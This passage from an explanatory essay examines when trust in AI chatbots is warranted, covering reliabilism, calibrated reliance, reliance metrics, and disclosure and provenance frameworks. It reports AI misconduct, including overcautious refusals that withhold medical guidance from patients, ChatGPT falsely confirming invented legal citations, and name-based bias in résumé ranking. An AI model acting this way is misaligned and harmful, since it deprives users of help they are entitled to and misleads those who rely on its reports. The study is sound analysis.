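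The philosopher Eamon Duede would say that such models only suggest hypotheses, and that later experiments justify those hypotheses. Rathkopf replies that people reasonably act on a model's output before it has been tested. Backcountry skiers, for example, use GenCast's forecasts to decide where to go, and finding out afterwards whether the snow was safe would do little to help them choose. Rathkopf also rejects what Duede calls "brute inductivism", or trusting a model only because it has been right before. AlphaFold and GenCast have good records, but scientists can also rely on established theory and a tested signal of where each model is likely to fail.

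Most chatbot users have much less than this. Rathkopf leaves open whether general-purpose models could become reliable in the same way, and says it is currently easier to build error checks around specialised ones. His second condition also needs qualifying, because whether an error is corrosive depends on what the user knows. If researchers know that a model tends to invent statistics when it summarises papers, the error is no longer corrosive for them, but it still is for a student who has never heard of this tendency.

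### Rare but serious errors

Anticipation is especially important when a single error would be disastrous. Humphreys argued in 2020 that some errors should make people stop regarding a system as reliable, even if those errors barely change its error rate. Suppose a police face recognition system has always picked out the right suspect, then places an innocent person at the scene of a murder. Its average accuracy is still excellent, but Humphreys thinks nobody should keep treating it as a source of knowledge.

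Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a real problem and gives several replies. A random error may be bad luck in an otherwise reliable system. Running the system again under similar conditions can help to show whether the error was random, because an identical error would suggest a systematic fault. If conditions have changed, for instance because people have started to wear masks, users should suspend their trust until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. If a better indicator of reliability becomes available, they should adopt it and revise their view. Other people should also scrutinise important outputs. An American system for monitoring prescriptions flagged a woman as a likely drug misuser because her pets' medicines were under her name. Someone who checked her medical history could have noticed the mistake.

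Repeating the run is a poor test for chatbots. A model that is asked for a reference on an obscure topic may invent a different one each time. Because the errors differ, each might look like bad luck, although the tendency to invent references is systematic. It would be better to count every serious error, identical or not. Durán's other replies are more persuasive, but they narrow the claim. Users may trust the system under certain conditions, which somebody has to work out.

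### Which questions should count?

A reliability figure always applies to some set of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, measured across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, measured in situations like the one at hand. Philosophers have debated for decades how to choose the set, which they call the generality problem. This problem is easier to manage for AlphaFold, which always answers the same kind of question, than for a chatbot, which people may ask about cooking, case law and history.

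Suppose a chatbot is right on 98% of common questions and 60% of obscure ones, and that a tenth of all questions are obscure. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%

The overall accuracy figure is correct, and it is a fair guide for someone who asks the same mix of questions. But it badly misleads anyone asking an obscure question, because the chance of a right answer is then only 60%. Of 1,000 answers, 58 will be wrong, and 40 of those will be answers to the 100 obscure questions. A historian who asks common and obscure questions equally often will get right answers only 79% of the time.

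Averages can also favour the wrong system. A rival that scores 99% on common questions and 55% on obscure ones is right 94.6% of the time overall, so it looks slightly better, but the historian would do worse with it.

Reporting a separate accuracy figure for each kind of question gives users more relevant information, but some groups can have too few questions for a precise estimate. If testers ask 100 obscure questions and the chatbot gets 60 right, its true accuracy on such questions is probably between 50% and 69%. If they split those questions into ten subjects and it gets six out of ten right in one of them, its accuracy on that subject could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

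Some philosophers propose defining the groups by similarity to the actual question and to the content of the answer, without looking at which answers were right, so that no one can rig the groups in hindsight. This seems sensible, but it leaves open how much similarity is required. Two questions about the same medieval king may look alike to a user even though hundreds of texts answer one and only a single unpublished thesis answers the other.

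Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. IBM had promoted it on its success in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark. (Disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong, but it does show that the American record was not enough to settle the matter.)

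The best reliabilist reply is that human experts raise the same problem. A family doctor's overall record is little evidence of how well she diagnoses rare tropical diseases, but patients still have good reason to trust her about common ones. The reply works if users can tell whether their question is common or unusual. Pritchard doubts that they can, in his argument that a usually reliable source may still be unsafe. If they can't, a chatbot's average accuracy may be the only figure they have, and it should carry less weight the more unusual their questions are.

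### The person, the stakes and the certifier

Users also differ in what they do with the answers. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) accepts computational reliabilism as a starting point but proposes three amendments. It illustrates them with a rescue robot that helps police and other emergency workers explore dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory.

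They argue first that reliability belongs to the person and the system together. The robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". A novice will conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that a contaminated room is safe.

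Out of every 100 answers the chatbot gives to obscure questions, 60 are right. A novice who believes all of them is right 60% of the time. Suppose a specialist recognises and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong answers and accepts the rest. Of her 70 resulting beliefs, 60 are true, so her beliefs are 86% reliable although she used the same system. A developer's accuracy figure is therefore only part of what a user needs to know.

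Schmidt and Blatt's second amendment is that the required level of reliability rises with the moral stakes. They draw on a well-known pair of cases in which you see a long queue at the bank on Friday and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that it opens then. If the worst outcome is a small fine, most people would say you know it will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, many would say you don't know until you have checked. Some philosophers disagree, saying that the stakes change only what you should do, not what you know.

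The practical advice is much the same in either case. Suppose acting on a right answer brings a gain G, acting on a wrong one brings a loss L, and doing nothing brings neither. If the chance that the answer is right is p, acting is worthwhile on average when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

At 94.2% reliability, this holds as long as the loss is less than about 16 times the gain, but at 60% the loss must be less than one and a half times the gain. So a user who applies the overall average to an obscure question may accept far too large a risk. The calculation also answers part of Humphreys's objection, since it gives serious errors more weight than trivial ones. It does not cover cases where an action would wrong somebody and no gain to others would make up for it, such as convicting an innocent person.

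The third amendment concerns how people find this out. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software, and a police officer cannot assess their work. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users, and the public, must depend on certifiers, which are institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to criticism. Official assurance schemes are one way to organise this. Certifiers should test how trained users interpret the system as well as how it performs alone.

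This brings back some of the transparency that reliabilism was meant to make unnecessary. According to Schmidt and Blatt, certifiers need a "construction model" of the system, which lists its main parts, important design choices, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. Without it, certifiers would not know where errors are likely to come from or what to test. A construction model is much less than a full account of how the system reached each result, so the central claim of reliabilism still holds, but outside evidence alone is no longer enough. Certifying a chatbot is also harder than certifying a radiation map, because the certifier must decide which questions to test and repeat the work when the developer changes the model.

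### Reasons that users can give

Angjelin Hila (2025) objects in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that even a well-certified system may leave its users unable to say why an answer is true. He distinguishes the reliable transmission of truths from a reflective understanding of why they are true. A language model may transmit truths reliably, but that alone does not give users reasons they can examine and defend. Hila thinks a society needs both transmission and understanding, and worries that people who hand over more and more of their thinking to reliable systems will lose the ability to judge claims for themselves.

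A reliabilist can reply that people have most of their ordinary knowledge without being able to defend it. A child knows there is a cat on the sofa because she sees it, though she cannot say anything useful about the reliability of human vision. Most adults could not defend their belief that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old against a determined sceptic. If knowledge required such a defence, we would know very little. Durán and Formanek can add that their view does require reasons from anyone who claims a system is reliable. A user may get those reasons from a certifier, as she gets most of her reasons for trusting a medicine.

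This seems a good answer to the claim that users lack justification, but a weaker one to Hila's worry about society. To measure a chatbot's track record, somebody has to know the right answers by other means. If historians stopped reading the archives and asked the chatbot instead, eventually nobody could test its answers to new historical questions. So reliabilists have a reason to want some people to keep the understanding that Hila values, even if most users can do without it on most subjects.

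In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Andrea Ferrario (2024) addresses the related question of when a person's assessment of a system's trustworthiness is justified. His answer is also reliabilist. A person's degree of confidence that a system is trustworthy is justified if it comes from a method of assessment that usually makes such confidence match how trustworthy systems actually are. Suppose two people are equally confident in a chatbot that deserves that confidence, one because its answers sounded professional and the other because she checked a varied sample of answers in her own field. On Ferrario's account, only the second is likely to be justified, because the first would probably have been just as confident in a worse chatbot that sounded equally professional.

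Ferrario's account lets us criticise a user's trust even when it turns out well, and test methods of assessment by comparing users' confidence with the measured performance of the systems. But the user may ask how she knows that her method of assessment is reliable. A strict reliabilist answers that she doesn't need to know, as long as the method is reliable. Durán and Formanek cannot easily give this answer, because they require reasons for claims of reliability. They could reply that, in practice, no further reasons are needed where people can check answers directly, for instance by comparing a forecast with the weather. This reply is more convincing for weather models, whose forecasts are checked every day, than for chatbots, whose users often never find out whether an answer was right.

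## The view that trust should match trustworthiness

While reliabilists ask when a system is good enough to believe, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, ask how to get users to rely on a system where it works and not where it fails. Lee and See begin their review with examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

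On this view, trust is the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Trust matters largely because machines are opaque. An operator who fully understood a machine could work out when to use it, but complex automation rarely allows this, so she relies partly on how much she trusts it. She only has to decide how far to trust it with the task in front of her, not whether it deserves trust in general.

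### What trust rests on

Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine:

- Performance is what the machine does, including how reliable it is now and has been in the past.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that.

Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise an article may draw on all of these kinds of information if its earlier summaries were good, she believes that it works from the article and not from memory, and the developer advertises it for this task. People also infer one kind from another, as when they conclude from a run of good results that the method must be sound. Trust tends to be sturdier when it has more than one basis.

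A chatbot's user can observe little of how it produces answers, so she has to guess the process from past answers or rely on the developer's account. If she guesses from past answers, her trust may seem better supported than it is, because her belief about the process adds no evidence beyond her impression of the chatbot's performance.

Trust can also come before any evidence of performance. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators trusted an automatic system highly from the start after reading what it was for. Appearances affect trust too. Readers found a research article more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author than with an informal one, although the photograph had no bearing on the research.

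### Ability, benevolence and integrity

These three bases build on an influential model of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what others do, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They think three perceived characteristics largely explain why people find someone trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so an engineer may deserve trust with calculations but not with customers. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

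A junior employee choosing a mentor needs all three. A manager may be brilliant and honest but not care about her, and she might then hesitate to tell him about her mistakes. A kind manager who doesn't know how the company works could damage her career. Predictability is not enough either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, his employees can predict his reaction, so they don't bring him any.

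Ability, which corresponds to performance in Lee and See's scheme, applies fairly easily to a language model. Benevolence, which corresponds to purpose, is harder to apply. If a language model has no intentions, it cannot wish its user well. But Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust only requires that the trusting person perceive the other party as acting with volition. A user who believes a chatbot is a well-meaning helper would therefore count as trusting it, even if she is wrong. So Mayer and colleagues' account may describe how people come to trust chatbots without giving them a reason to do so.

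Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. On this view, a model's benevolence depends on whether its developer means well, and Mayer and colleagues exclude the profit motive from benevolence. Profit may still be a reason to expect accurate answers, since customers want them, but they would call this a basis for cooperation, which needs only that the two parties' motives happen to coincide. Profit also gives a developer less reason to correct errors that customers never notice, and some reason to make the model agreeable.

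Integrity, which Lee and See link to process, raises two questions. The first is whether a model is consistent, which anyone can test by repeating a prompt. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave significantly different responses to identical prompts. The second is about commitment to acceptable principles, which has to come from the developer. Carson and colleagues accuse AI companies of marketing their products as authoritative while disclaiming responsibility for errors. If they are right, the companies' actions do not match their words, and Mayer and colleagues count that match as part of integrity.

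Human experts also contradict themselves, but Carson and colleagues point out that professional accountability and ethical obligations often support trust in them. Knowing that a developer is honest and well-meaning does little to help a user decide whether to accept a particular answer, because such a company can still release a model that invents references.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

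Trust that matches a system's average ability may still be a poor guide, so Lee and See add two requirements to calibration. The first, resolution, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of ability. If a model's accuracy ranges from 50% to 99% across subjects but a user's trust only varies between "fairly high" and "high", her trust has poor resolution.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The chatbot from the previous section is right on 98% of common questions and 60% of obscure ones. A user who expects every answer to have a 94% chance of being right is correct about the average, but her trust has no functional specificity. If she keeps that expectation after an update changes the model's accuracy, her trust also lacks temporal specificity.

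This is a practical response to reliabilists' difficulty in choosing one accuracy figure, because a user can trust a system more for some tasks than for others. Some evidence suggests that people can do this. In studies of simulated industrial plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lee and See also report that training helped air traffic controllers match their trust in a decision aid to the situations where it was reliable. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was imperfect divided their attention better between the display and the raw data.

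Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from "trustable" automation, whose abilities are easy to judge. The two can conflict, because the most capable methods are sometimes the hardest to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may occasionally be the better choice. For instance, a historian who asks 100 questions might get more use from a chatbot that answers 90 correctly and declines ten than from one that answers 95 correctly and gives no sign of which five are wrong.

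### How to measure appropriate reliance

Many studies only ask people how much they trust a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that such ratings do not show whether people rely on the system appropriately. A user might, for instance, trust a system highly only because it tends to agree with her. The paper adopts a stricter definition of appropriate reliance, which requires a person to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

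Even observing what people do can mislead researchers who only count how often people accept an answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and two users each decide which to accept.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 74 (92.5%) | 64 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| All answers accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 80 |

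The first user accepts 90% of the answers of a system that is right 80% of the time, so she seems to trust it too much. The second user's acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but he chose his 80 answers at random, so he is no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Both users accept 16 errors, but the first also accepts ten more right answers.

The first user is not very good at telling right answers from wrong ones either. Compared with someone who accepts every answer, she avoids four errors but gives up six right answers. If rejecting answers has no other downside, this is worthwhile only if accepting an error harms her more than one and a half times as much as accepting a right answer helps her. A measure of reliance therefore needs the acceptance rates for both right and wrong answers, and the stakes determine how to weigh them.

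Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask participants for their own answer first, then show them the AI's and let them change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes when one of the two is right and the other wrong. The participant may switch to a right answer or fail to, and may keep her own right answer or abandon it. These outcomes give two rates:

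relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where only the advice was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ all cases where only the participant was right

Suppose a participant and an AI disagree on 30 questions. The AI is right on 20 of them, and she switches to its answer on 15, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. She is right on the other ten and keeps her answer on six, so her relative self-reliance is 60%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a simpler figure, the switch fraction, which here is 19 out of 30, or 63%. This figure does not separate the four mistaken switches from the 15 correct ones.

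The method suits chatbots less well. People often consult a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, and having to commit to one first may make them more critical than usual. The method also leaves out cases where the user and the AI make the same mistake. Most earlier research concerned systems that choose a single label, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, whereas a chatbot may write ten sentences of which one is false. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) allows for partial errors in a numerical estimation task by counting a switch to a less wrong number as good reliance, even though the advice was incorrect. Nobody has an equally simple rule for judging reliance on a good summary that contains one invented statistic.

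Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results by these measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven with a positive effect, five with a negative one and six with no clear effect. Participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so the results may not hold for experts.

### What the model takes for granted

Lee and See's evidence comes largely from autopilots, navigation aids and simulated industrial plants. People can learn how far to trust such machines if the machines' competence is fairly stable, their failures are visible, and operators find out about their errors. Hallucination and hidden reasoning make all three conditions less likely to hold.

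Stable competence matters because trust changes slowly. In experiments with a simulated plant, a fault affected trust most when it occurred and less as time passed. Trust can adjust quickly enough when a pump develops a lasting fault. Operators can even learn to work with a large fault if it is constant, and a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more. A chatbot's accuracy can change from one question to the next, so a user who came to trust it on well-known facts may also trust it on an obscure citation a minute later. Developers also replace their models. Lee and See report that when a system starts out unreliable and then improves, people's trust stays lower than it should. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 may therefore trust current ones too little.

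Failures often show in physical equipment. A plant operator whom Lee and See quote used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and felt uncomfortable when computers took these cues away. A false sentence from a chatbot looks like a true one. The user can sometimes spot a contradiction or an absurdity, but an invented percentage in a summary is neither. (The *Royal Majesty* shows that older automation could fail quietly too.)

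Without feedback, even a careful user will misjudge a chatbot's accuracy. Suppose that 20 of its 100 answers are wrong, but she notices only five of these errors and believes the other 15 answers. The chatbot will seem 95% accurate to her, so even if she matches her trust perfectly to her experience, she will overestimate its accuracy by 15 percentage points. She may also decide that it is weakest in the subjects she knows best, because that is where she notices its errors. Similarly, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust in it more in a city they knew than in one they didn't.

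Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop in which people monitor a system less as they come to trust it, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Distrust can also sustain itself, because a person who stops using a system no longer sees how well it performs.

Supporters of the view can answer that these are design problems that better information would reduce. Lee and See recommend that designers show users how past performance depends on the situation and train them to recognise the different situations. This would help with errors that follow a pattern, such as invented references on obscure topics, but much less with errors that users cannot connect with any feature of the question.

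### Opaque systems and easy conversations

Chatbots may also encourage trust without giving users the information that would justify it. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues (2024), who examined ChatGPT and Google's Bard in 2023, make this argument in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*. Users did not know what data the models had learned from or why the algorithm produced a particular answer, but the conversation itself felt transparent. The interface was so simple that people soon stopped noticing it, much as an experienced carpenter stops noticing the hammer. The language of the answers was also easy to understand.

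Heersmink and colleagues suggest that this ease and human touches, such as the use of "I", lead some users to trust the answers more than they should. An obvious error interrupts the flow and makes the user think about the system again. When one of them asked ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted, it said Leonardo da Vinci painted it in 1815. A user who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 would notice the error and stop, but someone who had never heard of him might read on.

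People face a similar problem with human experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that they consider how well an expert argues, whether other experts agree with her and respect her, her track record, and her interests and biases. Heersmink and colleagues think that most of these clues work badly for chatbots. An answer may seem well argued only because the model writes well. Specialists can check particular answers but cannot vouch for all of them. ChatGPT's success in legal and medical exams gives it some track record, but a model may be less reliable on subjects that its training data hardly covers, and users don't know which those are. Users also cannot easily look for bias in training data that has not been disclosed.

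The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests mainly on philosophical analysis. Heersmink and colleagues cite research linking trust to how human a chatbot seems, but they did not test whether an easy conversation makes people accept more errors. They also go too far in saying that a user who doesn't know a topic cannot detect a hallucination, since they recommend comparing answers with other sources. An interface that people stop noticing is a fault only when they need to be cautious.

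They propose that chatbots point to their sources, indicate how confident they are and avoid passing for people. They accept that every reminder of a chatbot's limits interrupts the user, and ask developers to balance these reminders against a smooth conversation.

### What users say they do

Some users say they already adjust their trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday experience with ChatGPT. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and relied mainly on open questions. The results cover the 187 participants who had used such a system.

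About two thirds (68%) said they had come across hallucinations. While 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Only six people expressed unrestricted trust. 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. Many said they were stricter at work or university than with everyday questions. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context rather than mistrust the system in general.

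The study is good evidence that blanket mistrust was uncommon in this group. It is much weaker evidence of calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense, partly because many participants seem to have adjusted their trust to the stakes. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. Higher stakes are a good reason to check more, but ChatGPT is no more accurate when the stakes are low, so this participant's trust depended on how much an error would matter rather than how likely it was.

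Others relied on intuition and checked answers that seemed strange. Ryser and colleagues add intuition to the factors that shape trust. They recommend that users rely on it when they cannot verify an answer, but warn that it can create unwarranted confidence. Intuition helps only with errors that seem strange. One participant had not noticed any hallucinations but could not rule out having been affected by them, and the 18% who said they had never experienced one may also have missed some.

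Self-reports cannot reveal errors that the person never noticed. Unchanged trust is also ambiguous, because the person may have been a sceptic who expected mistakes or may have ignored them. Some participants contradicted themselves, saying that they always verified ChatGPT's output but accepted its summaries uncritically. At least two seem to have lost trust only because the survey showed them an example of a hallucination, so the survey changed some of the trust it was meant to measure.

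Other surveys suggest that people check much less. Ryser and colleagues cite one in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which only 27% of users in Germany checked AI content. The questions may partly explain the difference, because someone who checks only important answers could truthfully say both that she verifies AI output and that she relies on it unverified. The sample may also matter, because Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, which may have attracted people more interested in the subject than most.

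To judge whether the adjustments were accurate, researchers would need to know which answers each person accepted and which of those were right. Either user in the example of 100 answers could honestly say that she trusts the chatbot but stays critical. Ryser and colleagues propose comparing survey responses with chat logs. The logs would show what people asked and how they replied, but someone would still have to check whether the chatbot's answers were right and find out what users did with them.

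## The view that trust needs disclosure, challenge and outside oversight

A user who wants to match her trust to a chatbot's abilities depends on its developer for much of the information she needs. On the fourth view, a system that withholds this information does not deserve her trust. Karnatak and colleagues ask what a generative AI system must provide when it answers so that a particular user has good grounds for relying on the answer. They have in mind high-stakes professional work such as medicine, law and hiring.

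Supporters of this view object to judging reliance only by whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, because someone may accept a right answer for a bad reason. One lawyer may accept a correct case summary after reading the case, and another because the summary sounds authoritative. The second lawyer would probably do worse over many answers, some of them wrong, but a single correct answer does not show the difference between them.

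Philosophers of testimony commonly hold that a trustworthy source is competent and responds to the needs of the people who depend on it. Karnatak and colleagues take accuracy for granted and derive three further conditions from this idea: epistemic humility, epistemic access and resistance to epistemic injustice. They require only that a system behave in ways that give its users what they need. Because they do not assume that a model has beliefs, Pritchard's argument from belief does not count against their view.

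### Epistemic humility

A system has epistemic humility if it makes the limits of its competence clear while the user is deciding whether to rely on it. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes is not enough, because it appears under both good and bad answers. Epistemic humility has two parts. "Actionable limitation-signalling" means telling the user what to do about a limitation, such as which database to check. "Interactional humility" means keeping the warning in place as the conversation continues, including when the user asks for reassurance.

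Karnatak and colleagues illustrate both parts with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which two lawyers submitted a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. ChatGPT had presented the decisions without a warning. When others questioned whether the decisions existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, and it replied that they were real. A developer who improved only the first answer might not have prevented the second failure. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm, and Karnatak and colleagues still hold the lawyers responsible for not checking.

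Humility is separate from accuracy. A system lacks humility when it overstates its certainty about a correct answer, and shows humility when it labels an invented citation as unverified.

Too many warnings or refusals can also make a system less useful. AVA, an AI research assistant that draws on World Bank reports, declined 40–70% of questions when its collection held about 50 reports. Users took the refusals as a sign that it couldn't do much, which seems reasonable given how few reports it had. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, AVA declined fewer than 10% of questions, and Karnatak and colleagues say users could then read a refusal as a judgement about the evidence.

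### Epistemic access

Citations alone do not give a user epistemic access, which is the practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an answer. She must be able to check whether the evidence supports the particular claim, find out why the system selected that evidence, and challenge or correct the answer.

Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research tools, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which link their answers to legal sources. The versions they tested gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of the test questions. Some responses cited sources that did not exist. Others cited a real source that did not support the claim, which is harder to detect because a lawyer has to open the case, find the passage, work out whether it is part of the ruling or only a non-binding remark, and check that it is still good law.

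The study shows a weak link between claims and evidence, but it did not test whether lawyers could find out why a tool chose its sources or get an error corrected. Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would count in a tool's favour if representative lawyers could verify its answers in a realistic amount of time and had an effective way to correct mistakes. A tool that met this standard could still make occasional errors.

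### Resistance to epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers, as when a jury believes a witness less because of his race. Karnatak and colleagues require a system to give people equal credibility, whatever their names or other signs of identity suggest. They also require it to take seriously the need for guidance among users outside privileged professions.

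The hiring example concerns disclosure. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that companies could use to rank résumés against job descriptions, changing only the names on 554 résumés. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the comparisons by race. They favoured names associated with White men over those associated with Black men in all 27 combinations of model and occupation. A recruiter may never see a low-ranked résumé, so a candidate's name may keep his qualifications from being considered.

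Their medical case concerns the second requirement. The IatroBench benchmark worded each of 22 clinical problems as both a patient's question and a doctor's. The five models compared gave more complete guidance to the supposed doctor. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem was only told to seek professional help. The scenarios described people for whom the usual referrals were unavailable or had already failed.

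There can be good reasons to answer a doctor differently from a patient, since a doctor can monitor someone during withdrawal. Karnatak and colleagues accept this if the system is open about the difference and can justify it. But the patient did not get the information and could not tell from the refusals whether the model lacked it or was withholding it. Automated evaluation may miss this harm. A standard AI judge found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful.

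### Does every use need all three?

Karnatak and colleagues reject a single trustworthiness score because, they argue, a system cannot make up for failing one condition by doing well on another. Suppose one tool scores 0.95 for humility, 0.95 for access and 0.2 for resistance to injustice, and another scores 0.7 on all three. Both average 0.7, but if a use requires at least 0.6 on every condition, only the second passes.

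These scores are invented, because Karnatak and colleagues provide no scoring method. They say deciding what is adequate will often take judgement and further research. Their framework covers only uses that shape what people believe in settings where errors matter, and the required level varies with the risk, so someone who asks a chatbot to translate a menu does not need a way to appeal.

Even high-stakes uses probably don't always require all three conditions. A backcountry skier who relies on GenCast, the weather model discussed earlier, can see from the spread of its forecasts how uncertain they are, but she can't inspect how the model produced them or correct it. If access to the model's workings is necessary, she lacks good grounds for relying on the forecast. A reliabilist would say that the spread gives her good grounds because it has been tested, and this seems the better answer.

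The third condition, resistance to injustice, is necessary for warranted reliance only when bias affects the answer in question. In other cases it is better understood as a separate requirement of fairness. In the hiring case, the recruiter has reason to doubt the ranking because it depends partly on names. The psychiatrist, by contrast, may have excellent grounds for relying on the guidance she receives, even though a patient would have been refused it. The patient has a legitimate complaint about unequal treatment, but it gives the psychiatrist no reason to think that her own answer is wrong.

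Karnatak and colleagues could reply that some settings may require only a very low level of a condition. This would make the framework more plausible but harder to apply. Without agreed levels, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same legal tool, and neither could show the other was wrong. The framework is more useful for finding particular faults than for certifying that a system is good enough.

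### Provenance and the wider information environment

A chatbot that cites its sources clearly may still draw on bad ones. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) therefore add requirements for the environment in which systems find and publish information. They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, and focus mainly on AI agents that gather or produce knowledge without continuous human input. In one of their scenarios, an agent writing a market report finds a fictional story about a company's impending collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then repeat the report, so a user who compared their answers would find that they agreed, although all of them were based on the same fictional story.

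Marchal and colleagues want agents to be competent, falsifiable and epistemically virtuous. Developers should demonstrate an agent's competence in each domain before releasing it widely, including by testing whether it keeps up with changing facts. For example, an agent that learns there is a new pope should also update what it says about the Catholic Church's positions. An agent is falsifiable if it presents its claims in a way that lets people prove them wrong. On request, it should supply its evidence, explain how it vetted its sources and weighed conflicting ones, and state what would overturn its conclusion. Epistemically virtuous behaviour includes truthfulness and a readiness to revise mistaken claims.

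Falsifiability would have helped a reader of Illingworth's summary. If Claude had been required to cite the passage supporting the 27%, the reader could have looked for it and found that there was none. But falsifiability also requires agents to report their reasoning faithfully, and Marchal and colleagues concede that current models may give plausible explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer. They also warn that long explanations can overburden users.

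The technical proposals concern provenance, the record of where something came from. Each agent would carry secure credentials that identify its developer and model version. Signed records would show who created a piece of content, with what technology and on whose authority. When two agents disagreed, a third could examine their logs.

Another proposal is to create "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have vetted. Libraries and universities would maintain them for others to check AI output against. This would partly address Hila's concern that a society needs people who can judge claims without relying on AI. The public would help decide how much error is unacceptable in fields such as medicine and law, and developers would keep public records of important model updates and retracted outputs.

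Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that provenance shows where content came from, not whether it is true. A signed record could prove that a particular version of Claude wrote the 27% figure on a particular day in April 2026, but the figure would still be wrong. Such records could also help governments or companies watch people, and they would have large gaps if major developers did not take part. Most of the institutions in the plan do not exist yet, and the paper reports no experiments on whether its proposals would improve anyone's judgement.

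### Voluntary guidance from the EU and the United States

In April 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines are voluntary and contain seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. The group wrote that a system that cannot avoid occasional errors should be able to indicate how likely they are. It also recommended telling users about a system's capabilities and limitations, possibly including its level of accuracy. The guidelines end with a list of questions that organisations can use to assess themselves, but nobody outside the organisation has to check the answers.

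The main American framework, published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) advises organisations to test accuracy under conditions that resemble the expected use. It says they may also report results separately for different segments of the data, which is close to giving an error rate for each kind of question. The framework also covers the proficiency of the people who operate a system, and ways for users to report problems and appeal against outcomes.

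Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) call hallucination "confabulation" in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a supplement on generative AI. They define it as false content that a system states confidently, which, like Yona and colleagues' definition, excludes errors that come with a suitable warning. They note that a model may also invent reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer. Their suggestions include checking the citations in a system's output before and after the system is released, and studying how users interpret AI content and what they may do with it.

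NIST is revising the 2023 framework, from which the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes need not affect the advice on testing accuracy.

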